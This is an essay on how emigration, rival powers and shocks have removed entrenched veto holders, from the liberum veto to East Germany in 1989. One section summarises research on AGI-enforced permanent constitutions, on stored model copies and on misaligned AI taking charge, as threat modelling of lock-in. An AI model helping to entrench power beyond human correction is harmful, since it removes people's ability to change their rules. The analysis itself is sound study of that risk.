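# Exit, external rivals and outside shocks as ways of dislodging an entrenched veto holder

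## What a veto holder is and how outsiders can dislodge one

A veto holder is a person, group or state whose agreement is needed to change a rule. Examples include a president who can refuse to sign a bill and each member of an alliance that decides by unanimity. Many vetoes have limits. In the United States, for example, two-thirds majorities in both chambers of Congress can override the president. A veto holder is entrenched when it can keep its veto even though most of the people affected want it removed, because removing the veto also requires its consent.

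When the rules offer no way around an entrenched veto holder, change has often come from outside the rules. People or member states left, a rival power applied pressure, the holder lost a war, or an ally it depended on collapsed. The subject now comes up in AI governance because advanced AI might let a ruler enforce a rule without relying on anyone who could refuse, and might also leave no outsider strong enough to interfere.

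### Why the rules cannot remove an entrenched veto

The standard vocabulary comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, who defined veto players in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as individual or collective actors who must agree for the status quo to change. Some are institutional, such as a president or a legislative chamber, and others are partisan, such as the parties in a governing coalition. In *Veto Players* (2002), he built the theory around the "winset", the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo and that could therefore replace it.

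Suppose a country taxes income at 20%, and each veto player judges a rate only by its distance from the player's ideal rate. A player who wants 10% will accept anything from 0 to 20%, and a player who wants 30% will accept anything from 20 to 40%. The two ranges meet only at 20%, so the rate stays there. If the second player wanted 16% instead, it would accept anything from 12 to 20%, and the two could agree on any rate in that range. Adding a third player who wants 14% would make no difference, because that player accepts everything from 8 to 20%. Tsebelis calls this absorption, and it is why counting veto players can mislead. In general, the winset shrinks as veto players become more numerous, as their aims diverge and as each becomes more united internally.

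A veto is entrenched when the amending procedure requires the holder's agreement to remove it. The holder prefers to keep the veto and refuses, which blocks the removal however large the majority in favor.

The five permanent members of the Security Council are a modern example of entrenched veto holders. Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, an amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the member states have ratified it, including all five permanent members. The Council also needs the concurring votes of these five for any decision beyond procedure, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. Member states have still been able to amend the Charter in ways that left the five vetoes in place, for instance by raising the number of votes needed for a Council decision from seven to nine, so entrenchment blocks only changes that would take away something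 the veto holder wants to keep.

Tsebelis also expected blocked change to affect other parts of a political system. A parliamentary government that cannot change the status quo may resign. In a presidential system, where a government cannot fall so easily, a long failure to solve problems may lead to military rule.

### Exit, voice, rivals and shocks

Exit means leaving a state or institution, or moving one's money or work out of it. Voice means trying to change it from within, by protest, voting or petition. The economist Albert Hirschman paired the two terms in 1970. An external rival is a state or other power that the veto holder does not control and that could threaten, outcompete or replace it. An outside shock is a sudden event that the veto holder did not choose, such as a plague, a slump or the collapse of an ally.

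Outside forces of this sort can act on a veto holder in five ways:

- They drain it of people and money. Workers, taxpayers, investors or member states leave, and the holder has less to rule with. This can backfire. If the people who go are the ones who would have protested, their departure makes the ruler safer, an effect known as the safety valve.
- They raise the cost of refusal. Under sanctions, a threat of war or a deep slump, the holder can still say no but pays more for it.
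- They offer a visible alternative. People who can see a neighbour doing better under another rule have a reason to question their own, and that includes the holder's officials.
- They withdraw support on which the holder relied, such as a patron's troops, foreign loans or an export market.
- They remove the holder by force. When one state removes another's government by force or the threat of it, political scientists speak of foreign-imposed regime change.

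Departures, costs, examples and lost support mostly work by changing what a refusal is worth to the veto holder or to the people whose cooperation it needs. In the tax example, a boycott might make holding out at 20% as bad for the player who wants 30% as a rate of 15% would be. That player would then accept any rate from 15% to 45%. The player who wants 10% still accepts anything up to 20%, so deals between 15% and 20% become possible without any change to the rules. Force is different because a conquering army does not need the players to agree.

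Accounts of how a veto "fell" often fail to distinguish three outcomes. The holder may concede the matter in dispute but keep its veto for future ones. Someone else may replace the holder and inherit the same power, as Russia did when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 and it took over the Soviet seat on the Security Council, including the veto. Or the rule itself may change, so that nobody holds the veto any longer. A concession or a replacement can help bring about a rule change, but evidence that sanctions topple leaders, for example, does not show that they change constitutions.

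### The liberum veto, which outsiders protected

Outsiders may also want a veto to stay. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large elective monarchy, every deputy in the parliament of nobles (the Sejm) had the liberum veto. From the mid-17th century, a single objection could end the session and void everything it had already passed. Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no legislation, 32 of them because of the liberum veto.

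Poland's neighbours found this useful. The historian Jacek Kordel (2017) traced their commitments treaty by treaty in *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Eighteen-Century Alliance Treaties of the Neighbouring Countries, 1720–72*. In January 1719 King Augustus II, acting as ruler of Saxony, joined an alliance in Vienna that promised to help push Russian troops out of Poland. The Sejm had to ratify the Polish articles, but the Sejm of 1719–20 passed no laws, which Kordel attributes mainly to Russian and Prussian diplomats. In February 1720 Russia and Prussia pledged to preserve the Polish nobles' "liberties", chiefly the liberum veto, the free election of kings and a cap on the size of the army. They renewed such pledges for half a century. In a secret article of April 1764 they agreed to use armed force against any attempt to change the Polish political system. Russia wanted to control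 Poland, while Prussia wanted territory, which it could hope to get only from a weak neighbour.

Polish reformers still made some headway. Zielinska (2004), in *Russian Efforts to Preserve the Liberum Veto*, describes how the Sejm of 1764 partly restricted the veto in defiance of the Russian court's prohibition. But in February 1768, with Russian troops in the country, the Commonwealth signed a treaty by which Russia guaranteed the Polish constitution. From then on, Kordel writes, any plan for political change needed prior approval from St Petersburg. Russia tolerated majority voting on minor economic bills and kept the final say on everything else. Russia, which had protected the veto from outside, now held one itself, and it was far stronger than any deputy's. The same treaty obliged Russia to protect Poland's territory, but four years later Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third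 of it.

Russia, the veto's protector, was busy with wars against the Ottoman Empire and Sweden when a new Sejm met in October 1788. On the second day the deputies formed a confederation, a type of assembly in which, according to the Polish state archive AGAD (2022), the liberum veto did not bind and a majority could decide. The reformers therefore did not need unanimity to abolish the veto. Their constitution of 3 May 1791 replaced unanimity with majority voting, by a manoeuvre that the history site Polish History calls tantamount to a coup d'état. Its preamble, which the Sejm's *Constitution of Poland, May 3, 1791* gives in English, describes them as "willing to profit by the present circumstances of Europe".

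Those circumstances did not last. Russia went to war against the Commonwealth in 1792, alongside Polish magnates who opposed the reforms, and the constitution lasted less than nineteen months. Two further partitions, in 1793 and 1795, ended the state. Many historians count the liberum veto as a major cause of the collapse, though its effects are hard to separate from the damage done by the neighbours who protected it. For some seventy years Russia and Prussia had far more power over the veto than any Polish reformer, and they used that power to preserve it because a paralysed neighbour suited them.

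### AI-enforced rules

Guarding the liberum veto took many people, including deputies willing to take bribes, envoys in Warsaw and soldiers. An AI-enforced rule would not need them, because AI systems designed to uphold the rule would police and defend it, and no human official could refuse to enforce it.

The philosopher William MacAskill described how this might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. For illustration, he also assumes a hegemon, which could be a dominant country, company or coalition, or a world government. The hegemon wants to keep some constitution in force permanently and takes four steps to do so.

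1. It aligns an AGI with the constitution, so that the system understands the text and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce. The AGI might run the country outright. Alternatively, all military and police robots obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build robots that do not, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) in several places, so that the loss of one copy does not matter.
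4. It reloads the original AGI to check on successors that have gone on learning and whose goals may have drifted. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

MacAskill is summarising *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which gives more technical detail. Digital error correction would keep the stored values intact over very long periods. In a hard case, the institution could start several fresh copies of its AI, brief each one differently and have them debate it. A majority vote among many systems would cancel random drift. A very cautious institution could even forbid the kinds of reasoning that might lead its AIs to doubt the original principles.

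The argument depends mostly on the first step. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that nobody yet knows how to align an AGI reliably. They claim only that the whole design is feasible with enough time and effort, and they concede that almost nobody may choose to build an institution whose goals they could never revise. They expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge if alignment fails and developers continue anyway, so failure at the first step would not restore ordinary politics.

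If the design works, it closes the internal routes to change. Human rulers die and their successors want other things, but a stored copy does not change. Today an institution can delegate only to humans, whose aims often differ from its own, and a soldier or a clerk can refuse an order. Once AI does those jobs, protesters have no officials to win over, and voice loses most of its force. That leaves change to outsiders, and *AGI and Lock-in* says such institutions could pursue their values "until an external source stops them".

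Whether any external source of pressure would remain depends partly on how many powers there are. The state, company or coalition that first obtains AI able to do most human work (the first mover) might turn its lead into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. It would then have no rival. MacAskill notes that one country among several could also adopt the design at home, and that two countries could bind each other by an AGI-enforced treaty if each could verify the loyalties of the other's AI systems. Rivals would then exist but might be powerless. Under defence dominance, where holding territory is so much easier than taking it that no power can overthrow another, a veto holder would be safe from conquest, though it might still lose people and money if it let them leave.

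### The kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence help show whether outsiders can force change, and each has its own weakness. Theory explains why and under what conditions a veto holder might give way, but its results depend on its assumptions, and it shows little about how often those conditions hold.

Case histories show the order of events and sometimes the veto holder's own reasons, but many causes act at once. Tsebelis cites the breakdown of democracy in Chile, which Juan Linz attributed to the presidential system and Donald Horowitz to the plurality rule for electing presidents. Evidence from one country is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The famous cases also tend to be those in which the holder fell, which makes outsiders look more effective than they are.

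Statistical studies of many countries avoid the first problem but are subject to selection effects, which distort results when the cases in the data differ systematically from those outside it. For example, a list of sanctions that governments carried out omits rulers who gave way when sanctions were only threatened. More data will not necessarily help because, as Tsebelis points out, the cases that exist may differ from those that could have existed.

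Models and expert arguments about AI are not based on any observed case. They rest on guesses about technology that nobody has built, and changing one guess, such as whether attack or defence becomes cheaper, can reverse their conclusions.

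## Theory: when exit, rivals and shocks make a veto holder give way

### Exit as punishment and as relief

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) began with firms, whose managers have a reason to improve when customers leave and revenue falls. Hirschman thought economists trusted this mechanism too much. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though shippers could switch to trucks. Public money covered the railway's losses, so losing customers did the managers little harm, and the shippers who left first were the ones who would have complained most loudly.

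Exit from a state can have either effect. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) collects 18th-century arguments that it restrains kings. Merchants had begun to hold their wealth in money, shares and bills of exchange (written orders to pay, which they could send abroad). Montesquieu argued that a king could no longer seize such wealth at will and so had to govern more wisely. Adam Smith added that a landowner is tied to one country, while an owner of capital can move it to escape a burdensome tax. Nobody has to leave for this to work, since a ruler who expects capital to flee has a reason not to drive it out.

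By the 20th century, in Hirschman's view, the same mechanism often blocked reform. When a government planned to tax the rich or spread the gains of growth more evenly, wealthy citizens moved their money abroad, which made the reform more expensive and could amount to a veto. He expected capital flight to be less of an obstacle in the largest countries, because capitalists there felt they had nowhere else to go and so had to argue for their interests at home and accept some concessions.

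When people rather than money leave, the ruler may be glad to see them go. Before the First World War, emigrant ships carried away many of the socialists, anarchists and reformers who might have made trouble in Europe. Hirschman cites a study of Italy in the decade before the war which found that higher emigration was associated with a lower socialist vote. This fits the idea that emigration reduces opposition at home, but the same pattern would appear if workers with strong unions and parties had less reason to emigrate.

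Many of these governments were also extending the right to vote. Hirschman suggested that they could risk this because so many discontented people had left, though he had found no research on the link. If he was right, the exit of discontented people can sometimes make concessions more likely, because a ruler with fewer enemies at home risks less by granting them.

A state that is losing too many people can also stop them from leaving. In the 1950s both Ireland and East Germany lost people at a rate that alarmed their governments. Irish emigration reached 15 per thousand residents a year in 1956–61, and in 1958 Ireland adopted, without opposition, a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Exit seems to have worked in Ireland, but no veto holder there had to give up power for the plan. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Hirschman revised his account of exit and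 voice in 1993, after emigration and protest had grown together and brought East Germany down.

Where leaving is very easy, rulers may never become entrenched. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who disliked a chief joined another band. Hirschman noted, however, that such societies could not compete with centralised states that people could not easily leave. Competition between states can therefore favour the ones that are hardest to leave.

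### Tiebout's model of choosing where to live

The economist Charles Tiebout modelled this kind of choice in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), which dealt with a puzzle about public services. If people expect to pay for a park according to how much they say they want it, they will understate their interest, and the government cannot learn what they want by asking. Tiebout's answer was that at the local level people reveal it by where they live. A family that wants good schools and will pay high taxes for them moves to one town, and a couple with no interest in schools moves to a cheaper one. For this to work well, he assumed that:

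- people can move freely, and no job ties them to a place (he had them live on dividends);
- they know what every town charges and provides;
- they have many towns to choose from;
- one town's services neither help nor harm its neighbours.

He also assumed that each town has an ideal size and tries to attract residents when it is below that size.

Countries fit these assumptions much worse than suburbs do. There are only about 200 of them, most restrict immigration, and moving usually means finding a new job and often learning a new language. Hirschman objected that even within one country the ability to leave is unequal, because it depends on income and wealth. He blamed this inequality, which racial discrimination made worse, for the decay of parts of the big cities in the United States.

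The model also leaves out most of what matters about a veto holder. In Tiebout's basic version, each town's taxes and services are more or less fixed, and people sort themselves among the towns. An unpopular council could lose everyone who objects to it and carry on as before with the rest. It has a reason to change only if it needs the people who are leaving.

### A worked example

Suppose a veto holder gets 100 from the status quo and would get 60 after a reform. These numbers are invented and stand for everything the holder cares about, including revenue, safety and privilege. Refusing is better by 40, so the holder will concede only when outside pressure lowers the value of refusing by more than 40.

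If each 1% of the population that leaves reduces the value of refusal to the holder by 1.5, refusal is worth 100 − 1.5x after x% have left. The holder concedes when this value falls below 60, which happens once about 27% have left. If the people leaving are mostly opponents, and each 1% who leave also spare the holder trouble worth 1.0, the net loss is only 0.5 for each 1% and the threshold rises to 80%.

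Some rulers hardly need their people. If each 1% of the population that leaves lowers the value of refusing by only 0.1, losing everyone lowers it by 10, to 90, so no amount of exit is enough to make the ruler give way. A ruler who lives off oil wells or whose economy runs on machines might be in this position.

A threat of overthrow can make a veto holder concede when exit alone does not. Suppose that refusing reform brings a risk p of losing everything (a payoff of 0) and that reform removes the risk. Refusal is then worth 100 × (1 − p), which falls below the reform payoff of 60 when p passes 40%. Exit can lower this threshold. If 10% of the population has left and each 1% lowered the holder's payoff by 1.5, refusal without any risk is worth 85, and a 30% risk of overthrow is enough to make the holder concede.

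These thresholds assume that reform is worth 60 however many people have already left, which makes sense if reform would bring them back. If they have gone for good, the holder bears the loss whether or not it reforms, so only the departures that reform would prevent count in favour of conceding. But reform might also become safer as opponents leave, as Hirschman suspected happened in prewar Europe. If each 1% that leaves adds 0.75 to the value of reform, the threshold in the safety-valve case drops from 80% to 32%.

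The holder may have a third choice. Suppose it can give up 10 to seal the border and stop all departures. That leaves it with 90, compared with 60 from reform. Since it loses 1.5 for each 1% of its people who leave, it does better to seal the border once it expects to lose about 7% of them, far fewer than it would take to make it concede.

### Rulers who fear that change will unseat them

The worked example assumes that the holder loses 40 from reform. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, tried to explain such a loss by asking why a ruler would block a change that makes the whole country richer, when the ruler could tax the gains. Their answer is the political replacement effect, in which new technology and better institutions raise output but also unsettle politics, for instance by enriching a merchant class, and this can make the ruler easier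 to remove. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate the ruler after it has lost power.

Each period of their model runs as follows:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt an innovation, which costs nothing and multiplies output by α (a number above 1).
2. Chance determines how costly it would be to replace the ruler. The cost tends to be lower if the ruler has innovated.
3. The citizens keep the ruler or replace it. A new ruler always innovates.
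4. Whoever is now in power collects taxes.

Let μ stand for the ruler's advantage over challengers, and let γ (at least 1) measure how much of that advantage innovation destroys. A ruler who innovates survives with probability ½ + μ. A ruler who blocks survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). The last term appears because citizens can get the innovation by installing someone new, which counts against a ruler who withholds it. Both probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Because innovation makes power worth α times as much, the ruler innovates when

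α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

Suppose an innovation raises output by 20% (α = 1.2), γ = 3, and the ruler's advantage over challengers is μ = 0.2. The ruler survives with probability 0.7 after innovating and 0.9 after blocking. Innovating is worth 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 and blocking is worth 0.9, so the ruler blocks. A ruler with no advantage (μ = 0) would innovate, because blocking would cut its chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.3. A ruler with μ = 0.5 is safe either way and innovates for the extra tax. With these values of α and γ, only rulers with μ between about 0.17 and 0.33 block the change.

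A shock that weakens a ruler can therefore make that ruler resist change more. If μ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a ruler who would have innovated now blocks innovation. The model also does not imply that very secure rulers would give up a veto, since they accept innovation only because it does not threaten their hold on power.

Acemoglu and Robinson then add a foreign power that may invade and is more likely to succeed against a backward country. Suppose the ruler with μ = 0.2 would escape conquest with probability 0.5 if it blocks and 0.6 if it innovates. Innovating is now worth 0.84 × 0.6 ≈ 0.50, while blocking is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The ruler therefore innovates, even though doing so still weakens it at home.

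### Japan after 1853

Acemoglu and Robinson's main illustration of this reversal is Japan. The Tokugawa shogunate, a military government backed by large landowners, had taken power after many years of civil war. It put stability first and allowed almost no overseas trade. In 1842 Britain defeated China in the Opium War, and in 1853 an American fleet sailed into what is now Tokyo Bay. Japan's elites began to industrialise in self-defence. A short civil war brought down the shogunate in 1868 and formally restored the emperor, but the drive to modernise had already begun. The historian Philip Curtin, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, thought either side would probably have followed similar policies.

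The new government quickly stripped the great lords of their power. Within about fifteen years of the fleet's arrival, the threat had helped to remove one set of veto holders without an invasion. The new rulers took care to make themselves hard to remove. They left much of industry to a few wealthy families with whom they kept close ties, and later adopted a Prussian-style constitution that reserved most of the upper house for the ruling elite and gave the military sweeping powers.

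China faced the same foreign powers as Japan, and had lost the war that alarmed Japan. Yet in the figures Acemoglu and Robinson take from the economic historian Paul Bairoch, China's industrialisation per head fell from 4 in 1860 to 3 in 1913, while Japan's rose from 7 to 20. The scale sets Britain in 1900 at 100. A severe outside threat was evidently not enough by itself. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the history speculative and say it needs proper statistical testing.

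Russia after the Crimean War, another of their cases, shows how limited the concession can be. Tsar Nicholas I feared the political effects of industry, and Russia built only one railway line during his reign (1825–55). After Russia lost the war, his successor Alexander II built railways on a large scale, freed the serfs and brought in a Western legal system. He gave up a great deal that the landowners valued, but he remained an autocrat. The old elite had good reason to fear industrialisation, which brought unrest in the cities and, eventually, the revolution of 1905.

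### Olson on defeat and occupation

In Japan and Russia, rulers changed course to avoid conquest or further defeat. The economist Mancur Olson focused more on countries that lose completely. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that cartels, trade unions and professional associations are hard to organise because each member would prefer to let the others do the work. These groups therefore form slowly, and countries with long periods of peace and stable government accumulate many of them. Most of the groups can gain more by taking a larger share of the economy than by helping it to grow. They defend the rules that protect them, which slows political decisions and the spread of new technology.

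Olson argued that defeat and occupation destroy these interest groups. He used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so fast after 1945, while Britain, which had won the war and kept its interest groups, fell behind. In the worked example the veto holder decides when to concede, whereas on Olson's account the organisations that would have refused no longer exist.

Germany during the Napoleonic wars offers some support for the idea that occupation matters more than defeat. Acemoglu and Robinson recount that the French removed the old regime's institutions in the areas they ruled. Prussia lost to Napoleon but kept its own government, which reformed to catch up. It freed the serfs in 1807, but most small peasants did not benefit until the 1850s and 1860s.

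One objection to Olson's thesis is that West Germany and Japan might have grown quickly even with their old interest groups intact, because they had skilled workers, ruined cities to rebuild and foreign technology to copy. It is also unclear how much of the old order the occupiers removed. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), traced much of Japan's postwar industrial policy to officials and methods from the 1930s and the war years. Olson made an exception for groups so large that they bear much of the cost of slow growth, such as the main Swedish trade union federation. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone has to decide which groups are large enough to qualify.

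Acemoglu and Robinson object to the wider idea that groups block change to protect their income. They argue that a group that keeps its political power can use it to take a share of the gains from change. British landowners accepted industrialisation, even though it reduced the value of their land, because they expected to stay in control. If that is right, defeat helps only when it ends a group's political control.

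The result also depends on what the occupier wants, as Russia's defence of the liberum veto showed.

### Caplan's dilemma

All these arguments assume that there are other countries to flee to, copy or fear. The economist Bryan Caplan considered what would happen without them in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was writing about totalitarian states, which try to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, terror and control of the economy. His argument has four steps:

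1. Such a state lasts only if each new generation of leaders is as committed as the last.
2. Future leaders who see that people in freer countries are richer and happier lose faith in their own system.
3. A state can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it will then learn and grow more slowly. Eventually its rivals may be able to remove it at little risk to themselves.
4. A totalitarian world government would escape the problem, because its leaders would have no better society to look at and no rival to fall behind. It could stagnate safely.

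A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, since each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. Ordinary authoritarian governments face a much milder version of the dilemma. Many offer their people a reasonable standard of living, so they can allow contact with the outside world.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits in the passage quoted by Econlib (2008) that this involves guesswork.

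### Succession or outside example?

The timing of change in the communist states supports Caplan's first step. Stalin died in March 1953, and the first large release of prisoners began within a month. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed him, killed far fewer people and freed most of the slave labourers. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping had in effect privatised farming. Economic failure does not explain these dates well because, as Caplan's chapter points out, both regimes were secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

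The influence of outside examples is harder to show. The West was richer than the Soviet Union throughout Stalin's rule, so the difference in wealth cannot explain why change began in 1953 or sped up after Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985. It could still explain why new leaders relaxed their rule and which policies they copied. Deng toured Japan and Singapore in the autumn of 1978, shortly before the party endorsed his reforms, and Gorbachev had travelled in western Europe and Canada before he came to power. But Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, three years before he first visited the United States.

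Caplan later gave a purely internal explanation. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he argued that revolutions bring violent true believers to the top, while the stable regimes that follow attract cautious careerists, who far outnumber the believers after two generations. One of his readers suggested that dictators also eliminate anyone as ruthless as themselves, which leaves milder people to succeed them. Caplan thought China had been lucky to get Deng. He thought Gorbachev did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have kept him in power, and was too squeamish for that.

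Orwell imagined that a totalitarian state would lose its hold on citizens who met foreigners and found them much like themselves. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, Caplan replied that such contact would not seriously endanger the system and that the leaders were paranoid. This is consistent with Caplan's dilemma, which concerns future leaders rather than ordinary citizens. Together, the two views imply that the example of other countries has to work almost entirely through the elite.

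Knowing the outside world does not always soften elites. By 1989 China had been opening up for a decade, but its leaders still sent in the army against student protesters. According to The New York Review of Books, they feared an independent workers' movement like Poland's Solidarity, so at least one foreign example made them less willing to compromise. Kim Jong Un, who reportedly went to school in Switzerland, has kept his family's system in place since taking over North Korea in 2011.

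Succession looks like the stronger cause because it came before each of the main changes, while outside examples probably influenced what some of the new leaders did next. The evidence is thin, though. Caplan himself says the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it basically counts as one data point.

Caplan's third step also looks doubtful, at least for now. North Korea has fallen far behind South Korea, but it has nuclear weapons and an alliance with China, and nobody has removed its government. Caplan notes that totalitarian states do well at goals they can reach by mobilising resources, such as Stalin's rapid development of the atomic bomb. A state may stagnate in almost every other way and still deter an invasion. But Caplan allows that a closed state might survive for a few generations, so North Korea does not refute him.

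This weakens the case that a world government would be especially stable. If succession was the main reason entrenched rulers gave way, a world government would face the same risk, because its leaders would still die and careerists might still replace them. It would also have no foreign enemy. Orwell thought that hostile states prop one another up by keeping ideological fervour alive, and Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Econlib (2005), made the related point that a would-be despot would lose the usual excuse for emergency powers.

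A world government, however, would be safe from the kind of conquest that ended Nazi Germany. Caplan thinks Hitler would probably have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. A world government's subjects would also have no other country to move to, which is the basis of the legal scholar Ilya Somin's case against one.

In his Econlib summary of his chapter, Caplan named two dangers: technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and movement towards world government. The stored AI systems that *AGI and Lock-in* describes would remove that problem and could also help a dominant institution stay dominant. With uncontested military and economic power, such an institution could easily watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or leaving to settle uninhabited parts of space.

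## Case histories of exit: East Germany in 1989 and the American states in 1787–1790

People living under Caplan's world government would have nowhere else to go. East Germans in 1989 could go to West Germany, and the American states in 1787 could join a new constitution without waiting for unanimous agreement. Departures helped to end a veto in both cases, though in East Germany citizens left their rulers, while in America most of the states left behind the few that were blocking change.

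The order of events in a case history can rule out some explanations. For example, emigration that begins after a government falls cannot have toppled it. Letters and minutes can show what people wanted and how one step led to the next. But a single case cannot show how often the same steps lead to the same result. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans, more than 1% of the population, sailed from the port of Mariel to the United States in about six months, but Fidel Castro's government survived.

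### East Germany before the Wall

The veto holder in East Germany (officially the German Democratic Republic, or GDR) was the Socialist Unity Party (SED), which ruled from the state's founding in 1949. From 1968 the constitution gave the party the leading role. Only parliament could change that, and it did what the party's leaders wanted.

Leaving East Germany was fairly easy at first. The government closed the border with West Germany in 1952, but people could still take a train to East Berlin and cross into the western half of the city. About 2.7 million people, roughly one in seven of the population, left between 1949 and August 1961, and around half of them were under 25.

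These losses did lead to a concession. In June 1953 the Soviet leadership counted 447,000 departures since January 1951 and told the SED to stop pushing farmers into collectives and to ease the pressure on small businesses and the churches. The party announced the new policy within days, but it kept a recent increase in work quotas. On 17 June strikes and protests broke out in hundreds of towns, and Soviet tanks crushed them. Emigration had changed some policies, mainly by alarming the Soviet leadership, but the party kept its monopoly on power.

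In August 1961 the government began to build the Wall. Like the ruler in the worked example, it sealed the border rather than reform.

### Letting opponents go

With the border closed, the government could choose who left. In November 1976 it allowed the dissident singer Wolf Biermann to travel to Cologne for a concert, then took away his citizenship so that he could not return. Many of the writers and actors who protested on his behalf left over the next few years. The government also sold political prisoners to West Germany, which paid about 3.4 billion marks for some 33,000 of them between 1963 and 1989. Emigration had become a deliberate safety valve for dissent. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, which draws on more than 500 application files, found that active opponents were more likely to get permission to leave.

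For a long time the policy seems to have worked. Poland had Solidarity, a trade union with millions of members, while the East German opposition of the 1980s consisted mostly of small groups that met in Protestant churches. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, attributed this weakness partly to West Germany, which took in people who might otherwise have organised at home.

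But each departure also encouraged others to apply. In 1984 the government let about 35,000 people leave, apparently hoping to be rid of the problem, and by the middle of 1989 more than 100,000 applicants were waiting. Many had lost their jobs for applying, so they had little more to lose by protesting. In Jena in 1983, would-be emigrants combined exit and voice by dressing in white and standing silently in a circle in a public square. Mueller (1999), in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, argues that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under such a regime.

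In *Political imprisonment and protest mobilization*, Steinert and Dworschak (2022) argue that jailing dissidents in the GDR also made protest easier, because prisoners formed networks inside and came out with the standing to lead.

### The summer and autumn of 1989

The East German government lost control of its border because of a decision in Budapest. Hungary's reform-minded communists began taking down the fence on their border with Austria in May 1989. East Germans could go to Hungary on holiday, and that summer thousands stayed on, hoping to cross. On 19 August more than 600 ran through a border gate during a picnic while the Hungarian guards stood by. On 11 September Hungary suspended a 1969 agreement under which it had stopped East Germans from leaving for the West, and about 25,000 crossed by the end of the month. Thousands more climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy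 in Prague.

The protests grew after this exodus had begun. In Leipzig people gathered on Monday evenings after prayers for peace at St Nicholas's Church. The crowds grew from about 1,000 on 4 September to several thousand on 25 September, about 70,000 on 9 October, perhaps 120,000 a week later and around 300,000 by the end of October. The figures are estimates, but nobody disputes the trend.

The march of 9 October was the most dangerous. Party newspapers had praised the Chinese government for its massacre of protesters in June, and Leipzig was full of police and armed militia. The crowd was much bigger than the authorities had expected, no clear order came from Berlin, and the local commanders held back. Dale, in *Who were ‘the people’?*, quotes a marcher who had walked into a Leipzig crowd alone and begun to shout: "I saw police but felt no fear."

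The Soviet Union had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany, and they stayed in their barracks. Gorbachev had decided not to use force to save the governments of eastern Europe, so the SED could no longer count on the help that had rescued it in 1953. The loss of Soviet support and the emigration happened at the same time, so the effect of emigration is hard to isolate.

On 18 October the party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, with his deputy, Egon Krenz, but kept its veto. The exodus then resumed through Czechoslovakia, whose government complained, and the party drafted new travel rules in response. On the evening of 9 November a party spokesman, Günter Schabowski, wrongly told reporters that the rules took effect immediately. Crowds went to the crossing points in Berlin, and the guards, who had no instructions, eventually let them through. The constitution changed only on 1 December,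 when parliament removed the party's leading role from it.

About 344,000 people moved to West Germany during 1989, roughly 2% of the population.

### Did leaving help the protests?

Hirschman's original theory suggested that flight should have weakened the protests by taking away the keenest critics. The sociologist Detlef Pollack, who watched the Leipzig events closely, pointed out that they contradicted this. In his 1993 article Hirschman accepted that flight and protest had reinforced each other. Applying to leave had been a private matter between a family and an official. Once people were leaving through embassies and on special trains, and West German television was showing them every night, everyone could see how many wanted to leave. Citizens who had been loyal, or just quiet, began to ask why so many were going and what would have to change to make them stay.

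The slogans in Leipzig reflect this shift. In early September would-be emigrants chanted "We want out". Others soon answered "We're staying here", which was partly a threat. Some activists there told Hirschman in 1992 interviews that it had meant "You won't get rid of us". He also noted that demonstrators in Dresden may have used it first, and more literally, to say that they would not leave the street.

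If departures both inform the people who stay and remove potential organisers, their effect on protest should depend on how many leave. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim tested this in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003) by comparing emigration and protest across East German counties. They found an inverted U, with protest highest where emigration was moderate and lower where it was either slight or very heavy. A few departures from every workplace show those who remain that discontent is common, but losing half a church group can leave no one to organise a meeting.

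The comparison between counties is better evidence than a national timeline, since every county had the same government and faced the same Soviet policy, but it cannot establish causation. Discontent was stronger in some counties than in others, and it could have produced both emigration and protest there without either causing the other. But discontent alone would not obviously explain why protest fell where emigration was heaviest, so the loss of organisers is a plausible part of the explanation.

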